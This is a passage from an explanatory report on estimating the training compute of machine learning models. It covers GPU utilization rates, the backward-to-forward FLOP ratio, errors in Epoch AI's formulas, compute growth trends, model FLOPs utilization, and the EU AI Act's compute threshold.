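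Tan and Le (2021), at Google, found the same inefficiency without using a profiler. In *EfficientNetV2*, they noted that depthwise convolutions "often cannot fully utilize modern accelerators". They replaced the expansion and depthwise layers in each block of EfficientNet-B4, a larger relative of the network Hobbhahn tested, with one ordinary 3 × 3 convolution. Doing this only in the early stages raised the FLOP per image by 67%, from 4.5 to 7.5 billion, yet training on a V100 was 39% faster, rising from 155 to 216 images per second.

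With the layers replaced in all stages, the network needed 34.4 billion FLOP per image and ran at 206 images per second. Multiplying the two figures shows that the V100 did about ten times as much arithmetic per second as with the original network. A gap as wide as the one Hobbhahn considered implausible can therefore be real, although the experiment does not separate the effect of waiting for memory from that of poor software, and the V100 is a newer chip than the P100.

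His low rates are therefore more likely to reflect slow networks than a faulty count. Applying the 30–75% range to a network built from depthwise convolutions could then greatly overstate its training compute. If the true rate under the same counting convention is 4%, even assuming 30% gives an estimate more than seven times too high.

### From one GPU to large training runs

All 13 of Hobbhahn's networks were image classifiers, while the largest training runs produce language models. Language models do most of their arithmetic in large matrix multiplications and have no 3 × 3 filters for Winograd's method to speed up. The high nominal utilization rates of networks such as VGG16 therefore don't show what rates a language model can reach.

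The peak is also harder to approach on newer chips. The V100's FP16 peak of 1.25 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s is more than ten times the P100's FP32 peak, but its memory bandwidth, which the University of Toronto lists as 900 gigabytes per second, is only about a quarter higher. To reach its peak, the V100 must perform about 139 FLOP for each byte it moves to or from memory, compared with 13 for the P100. The V100's FP16 peak is also about eight times its own FP32 peak, yet PyTorch reported that mixed precision made training on it only 1.5 to 5.5 times as fast. Switching a network to mixed precision on the same chip, and measuring it against the FP16 peak, would therefore lower its utilization rate by between a third and four fifths.

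Using several GPUs adds losses that a single GPU doesn't have. On eight P100s, TensorFlow's ResNet-152 ran at 98% of eight times its single-GPU speed, but VGG16 reached only 88%, and 73% when the system had to read real images. One likely reason is that VGG16 has more than twice as many weights, and the GPUs must combine their updates after every batch. With 64 older K80 GPUs spread over several servers, Gordon reported speed-ups of 59-fold for one network and 52-fold for another.

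In these tests, every GPU held a complete copy of the network. A large language model does not fit in one GPU's memory, so developers also have to divide the model across several GPUs. The GPUs then exchange intermediate results during each forward and backward pass, and some sit idle until others finish. Hobbhahn used one GPU and networks small enough to fit on it, so he could not have measured this waiting.

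## How the estimates changed from December 2021 to 2026

In December 2021 Hobbhahn and Sevilla published a follow-up on the backward-forward ratio, which affected later estimates more clearly than the utilization rates did. They derived the ratio from the equations of training and compared it with profiler data. Their article, now on Epoch AI's website, justifies the factor of 3 in OpenAI's operation-counting method and explains when the factor fails.

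### Deriving the backward-forward ratio

Take a linear layer with n inputs and m outputs, which has n × m weights, and a batch of b examples. In the forward pass, each output needs one multiply-add per input. At two FLOP per multiply-add, the layer takes

2 × n × m × b FLOP

The backward pass needs two more products of the same size, one for the gradients (how the error depends on each weight) and one for the preceding layer's calculation. Each takes 2 × n × m × b FLOP. The first layer has no preceding layer, so it needs only the gradients, and its ratio of backward to forward FLOP is 1:1. The ratio for later layers is 2:1.

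After each batch, the software also updates the weights. In stochastic gradient descent, the simplest method, it multiplies each gradient by a fixed number and adds the result to the weight, which takes 2 FLOP per weight. Hobbhahn and Sevilla counted this as part of the backward pass:

ratio = (first layer + 2 × other layers + weight update) ÷ (first layer + other layers)

"First layer" and "other layers" stand for their forward-pass FLOP. For a network of linear layers, ignoring biases and ReLUs, the formula shortens to one that Hobbhahn and Sevilla did not print:

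ratio = 2 − s + 1/b

Here s is the first layer's share of the forward-pass FLOP. The ratio approaches 3 for single examples when the first layer is small, and 1 for large batches when the first layer accounts for nearly all of the forward-pass FLOP. The update matters even less in convolutional layers, because the network uses each weight at many positions in the image.

Hobbhahn and Sevilla built a network called OneNet to reach the upper limit. It has one input, followed by layers of 4,096, 128 and 10 units. That makes 4,096 + 524,288 + 1,280 = 529,664 weights, with less than 1% of them in the first layer. The short formula gives OneNet a ratio of 2.99 at a batch size of 1 and 2.01 at 64. Their LinearNet takes a whole colour image as input and has 99.9% of its weights in the first layer, so its ratios are 2.00 and 1.02 at the same batch sizes.

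The profiler data followed this pattern. OneNet's ratio started near 3:1 and fell towards 2:1 as the batches grew, and LinearNet's fell towards 1:1. In a small convolutional network, adding layers after the first raised the ratio towards 2:1. Some ResNets had ratios other than 2:1, which Hobbhahn and Sevilla attributed to operations the profiler had missed. They had also edited the data, deleting suspected duplicates and adding multiplications they believed the profiler had left out, so the measurements were not an independent test and are weaker evidence than the derivation.

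The choice of update method has little effect on the ratio at normal batch sizes. Adam, a more elaborate method, takes an estimated 18 or so FLOP per weight, which changes the last term of the short formula from 1/b to 9/b. At a batch size of 64, this adds 0.125 to the ratio.

A reader objected that FLOP counts could mislead because software that derives gradients automatically adds running time. In the reader's experience, a hand-written gradient calculation took two to three times as long as the original function, while automatic tools typically took about ten times as long, at least as of five years earlier. Hobbhahn and Sevilla replied that OpenAI had found rough agreement between operation counts and GPU time. They considered the theoretical count appropriate for comparing methods across different hardware, where the overhead is a distraction, and GPU time better for comparing particular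 setups because it includes the overhead.

Overhead that large is also inconsistent with the TensorFlow benchmarks. If training VGG16 had taken ten times as long as its forward pass, the forward pass would have run at about 4.5 times the P100's peak FLOP/s. Even Winograd's method with 4 × 4 blocks reduces multiplications only by a factor of four, which is too little to explain that speed.

### What the 2022 guide took over

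In its 2022 guide, Epoch AI multiplies the forward-pass FLOP by 3 and refers readers to the follow-up for details. The guide recommends counting operations whenever a paper gives enough information, because utilization is hard to estimate, and using GPU time as a check. Neither method uses a profiler. Profilers have faults, and they also don't help with models that other people have already trained.

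For the GPU-time method, the guide recommends utilization rates of 30% for large language models and 40% for other networks. These recommendations draw on Hobbhahn's 30–75% and on other evidence. Researchers at NVIDIA, Stanford and Microsoft had reached 43–52% when training language models across many GPUs, and Google had reached 56.5% with its language model LaMDA. Published estimates for two other large models were lower, at 25% for GPT-3 and 39% for GShard. Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, a group that trains open language models, suggested that about 40% was achievable on NVIDIA's A100. The guide also cites two assumed rates, 33% from OpenAI and 10–25% from a draft report on AI timelines.

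The default for language models is near the bottom of the reported rates. This is defensible because several of the high figures came from teams working to maximize utilization, but the evidence would also have supported 40%. In an earlier version of the guide, Epoch AI said it was "uncertain about what utilization rate is best". The new defaults changed the estimates little. The estimate for iGPT-L fell from 8.9 × 10²¹ FLOP at OpenAI's 33% to 8.1 × 10²¹ at 30%.

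The guide also repeats Hobbhahn's belief that PyTorch had switched to half precision automatically, but it recommends assuming FP32 when in doubt. Wrongly assuming half precision could distort an estimate more than choosing the wrong default rate, because the V100's peak is eight times as high in half precision as in FP32.

For a few models, the team could calculate training compute by both methods, and the results differed by at most a factor of 1.7. If the team assumed utilization of 30–40% and the whole difference came from that assumption, actual utilization was between about 18% and 68%. The comparison is reassuring, but it covers only models whose developers disclosed enough for both methods, and the GPU-time method matters most for the other models.

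### Errors in the guide

In the guide's appendices, the formulas for recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step, multiply the forward pass by 3.5, while the main text uses 3. The 3.5 is apparently left over from an earlier estimate, since the appendix on dropout gives a backward-forward ratio of 2.5. Replacing 3.5 with 3 lowers a result by 14%.

A mistake in the original table of formulas was far larger. For a convolution with D filters of K × K weights per channel, applied to an image of H × W pixels with C channels, the table gave

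2 × H² × W² × C × D ÷ S² FLOP

where S is the number of pixels the filter moves at each step. This formula connects every output to the whole image, as in a linear layer. In a convolution each output depends only on a patch of K × K pixels, and the corrected table has

2 × K² × C × H × W × D ÷ S² FLOP

Epoch AI did not correct the worked example below the table. The example applies 16 filters of 5 × 5 to a 400 × 400 image with five channels, in steps of two pixels, and still gives 1.0 × 10¹² FLOP per image. The corrected formula gives 1.6 × 10⁸, 6,400 times less. The example also includes a recurrent layer that takes 1.3 × 10⁹ FLOP per image, which the guide ignored because the convolution seemed much larger. Counting both layers correctly lowers the total training compute from 7.9 × 10¹⁸ to about 1.1 × 10¹⁶ FLOP.

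The wrong formula also remains in Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the documentation for its current database. It is unclear whether anyone used it for a database entry. An estimate thousands of times too high should stand out when compared with an estimate based on GPU time, which is a good reason to calculate both.

### Why the growth trend hardly moved

Sevilla and colleagues found that training compute doubled about every 5.7 months from 2012 to 2022, compared with OpenAI's estimate of 3.4 months. They attributed the gap to the small samples in earlier work and to the assumption of a single trend. The estimation methods cannot explain it, because Sevilla and colleagues used the same two methods as OpenAI.

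When Sevilla and colleagues restricted their data to roughly the period OpenAI had studied, they found that compute doubled every 3.7 months. A few very large models, such as AlphaGo Zero, make the trend steeper when they fall at the end of the data, and have less influence when the data continue to 2022. The team therefore treated the largest models since late 2015 as a separate group, whose compute doubled about every ten months, although it was not confident in the distinction.

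The assumed utilization rate has little effect on such a trend because a doubling time depends on the ratios between models' compute estimates. If every estimate used the GPU-time method, raising the assumed rate from 33% to 40% would increase them all by 21%, or 0.28 doublings. At 5.7 months per doubling, the trend line would keep the same slope and reach any given level about 1.6 months earlier.

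A utilization rate that changes over time would bias the slope only slightly. If real utilization doubled between 2012 and 2022 but the estimates used a constant rate, they would leave out one doubling out of about 22, and the true doubling time would be 5.4 months instead of 5.7.

Later estimates of growth are similar. In 2024, using three times as many compute estimates, Epoch AI found that the compute of notable models had grown 4.1-fold per year since 2010, doubling every 5.9 months. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated on 5 November 2026, reports that the compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold per year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. The two figures cover different groups of models, so the higher one does not show that growth has accelerated.

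### Utilization without a profiler

In 2022 Google's researchers introduced model FLOPs utilization, or MFU, the rate based on nominal FLOP, with their language model PaLM. *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) gives the calculation, which amounts to

MFU = tokens per second × (6N + 12 × L × H × Q × T) ÷ peak performance

Tokens are the words and word fragments that a language model processes, and N is the number of parameters. Each parameter takes one multiply-add per token, or 2 FLOP, in the forward pass. Including the backward pass triples this to 6 FLOP. The second term covers attention, the step in which the model compares a token with the others in its sequence. It depends on the number of layers (L), the number of attention heads per layer (H), the size of each head (Q) and the sequence length (T).

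MFU is close to Hobbhahn's theory method, except that it counts multiply-adds consistently and uses elapsed time instead of GPU time. Developers can calculate it without a profiler because they already record how many tokens they process per second. MFU is also less sensitive to recomputation than hardware counters are, which *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) cites as an advantage for comparing training efficiency.

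The factor of 3 is still standard. *ForgeTrain* (2026), a project in which AI developed training software, added up the forward-pass FLOP of each operation and tripled the total.

MFU still depends on choosing the right peak. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) tests an 8-billion-parameter model that takes 57.9 billion FLOP per token, 22% of it for attention. Some of the runs used 4-bit numbers, but the researchers calculated MFU using the chip's 16-bit peak so that they could compare training speeds, and noted that the result can exceed 100%. Using such an MFU in the GPU-time method would require the 16-bit peak as well.

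Some developers now publish their rates, and two reports from 2026 give values below the guide's 30% default. The *Beam Model Technical Report* gives a steady MFU of 21% in pretraining, the main phase of training, on NVIDIA B300 GPUs. Slow periods after restarts reduced the average to 18%. In a later phase with longer texts, the median was 13.7%. *EngGPT2* reports an average of about 21% and a peak of 31% in a phase that ran for 23 days on up to 512 GPUs. The average fell to about 8% in a later phase, and the developers attributed the drop to extra work that depended on the training data. They calculated a total of 5.7 × 10²² FLOP from the measured rates. Applying the 30% default to the 23-day phase would have overestimated its compute by about 43%.

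Well-optimized models do better, reaching 35–45% of a chip's performance, according to the Uptime Institute's *GPU utilization is a confusing metric* (2025). It also found that training servers operate only 80% of the time on average. If a developer reports the whole time it occupied the GPUs, the appropriate rate for a well-optimized model is therefore 28–36%, which includes OpenAI's original guess.

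### The current database

Epoch AI's database now covers more than 3,200 machine learning systems, according to Epoch AI's overview of its work. The rules for estimating compute have changed little since 2022. Epoch AI still prefers operation counts and gives this formula for language models:

training compute = 6 × parameters × training examples × epochs

For the GPU-time method, it gives 30–50% as the typical utilization of large distributed runs. If developers don't report a rate, it bases its estimate on comparable models from the same period. The worked example for iGPT-L still uses 30%.

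Epoch AI now also gives each entry one of three confidence levels. "Confident" means that Epoch AI sees a 90% chance that the true value is within a factor of 3 of the estimate. The factor is 10 for "Likely" and 31 for "Speculative". Epoch AI's *Changelog* dates this definition to June 2024.

An unknown utilization rate does not by itself move a language model out of the top category, because the ends of the 30–50% range differ by a factor of only 1.7. The number format can matter more. MedBERT, a medical language model, was trained for one week on one V100, but its developers did not report the format or whether they used tensor cores, which Epoch AI estimates could change the result by a factor of four. Real utilization rates can also fall outside the assumed range. Beam's averaged 18%, although even an estimate based on 50% would have been within a factor of 3.

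### Estimates with legal consequences

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Its developer must then notify the European Commission and meet additional safety obligations. The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, published on 18 July 2025, explain how developers should estimate the FLOP used in training.

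In an annex, the European Commission gives updated versions of both of OpenAI's methods. The GPU-time formula is C = N × L × H × U, where N is the number of chips, L the duration, H the peak performance and U the utilization rate. OpenAI's formula multiplies the same four quantities. For the operation count, the annex gives C ≈ 6 × P × D, where P is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Developers may choose either method, but they must document their assumptions, and the result must be accurate to within 30% of the reported estimate. They don't have to count recomputation that saves memory, so MFU is the appropriate utilization rate.

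The margin is much narrower than Epoch AI's factor of 3, and estimates based on a default utilization rate would often fall outside it. The Commission assumes 50% in its examples without explaining the choice. In one example, a language model used 370,000 GPU-hours on NVIDIA H100s, which gives 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP at 50% utilization. At the 21% reported for Beam and EngGPT2, the same GPU time would give 2.8 × 10²³ FLOP. An estimate based on 50% stays within the margin only if the real rate is between 35% and 65%.

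The Commission's shortcut for counting operations can also be inaccurate. Developers may use 6 × P × D if the number of parameters is well above one twelfth of the number of tokens in the model's context, because the Commission states that attention is then negligible. At a context of 8,192 tokens, the parameter count of the 8-billion-parameter model in the 4-bit tests is more than ten million times that threshold, yet attention took 22% of its FLOP. The rule was probably meant to use the width of the model's layers instead of its parameter count. The full count for this model is about 20% above 6 × P × D, so the shortcut would still be within the margin, but with longer texts the error could exceed it.

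*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, recommended the GPU-time method as the main one for regulation. Heim and Sevilla co-wrote it, even though Epoch AI prefers operation counts for its database. The difference makes sense because developers can measure their own utilization rate, whereas outsiders usually have to guess it. The GPU-time method also covers unusual training techniques and does not require developers to reveal their architecture or dataset size. The study recommended operation counts as a cross-check. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, the simple formula gave 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP and a detailed count gave 4.06 × 10²⁵, a difference of about 6%.
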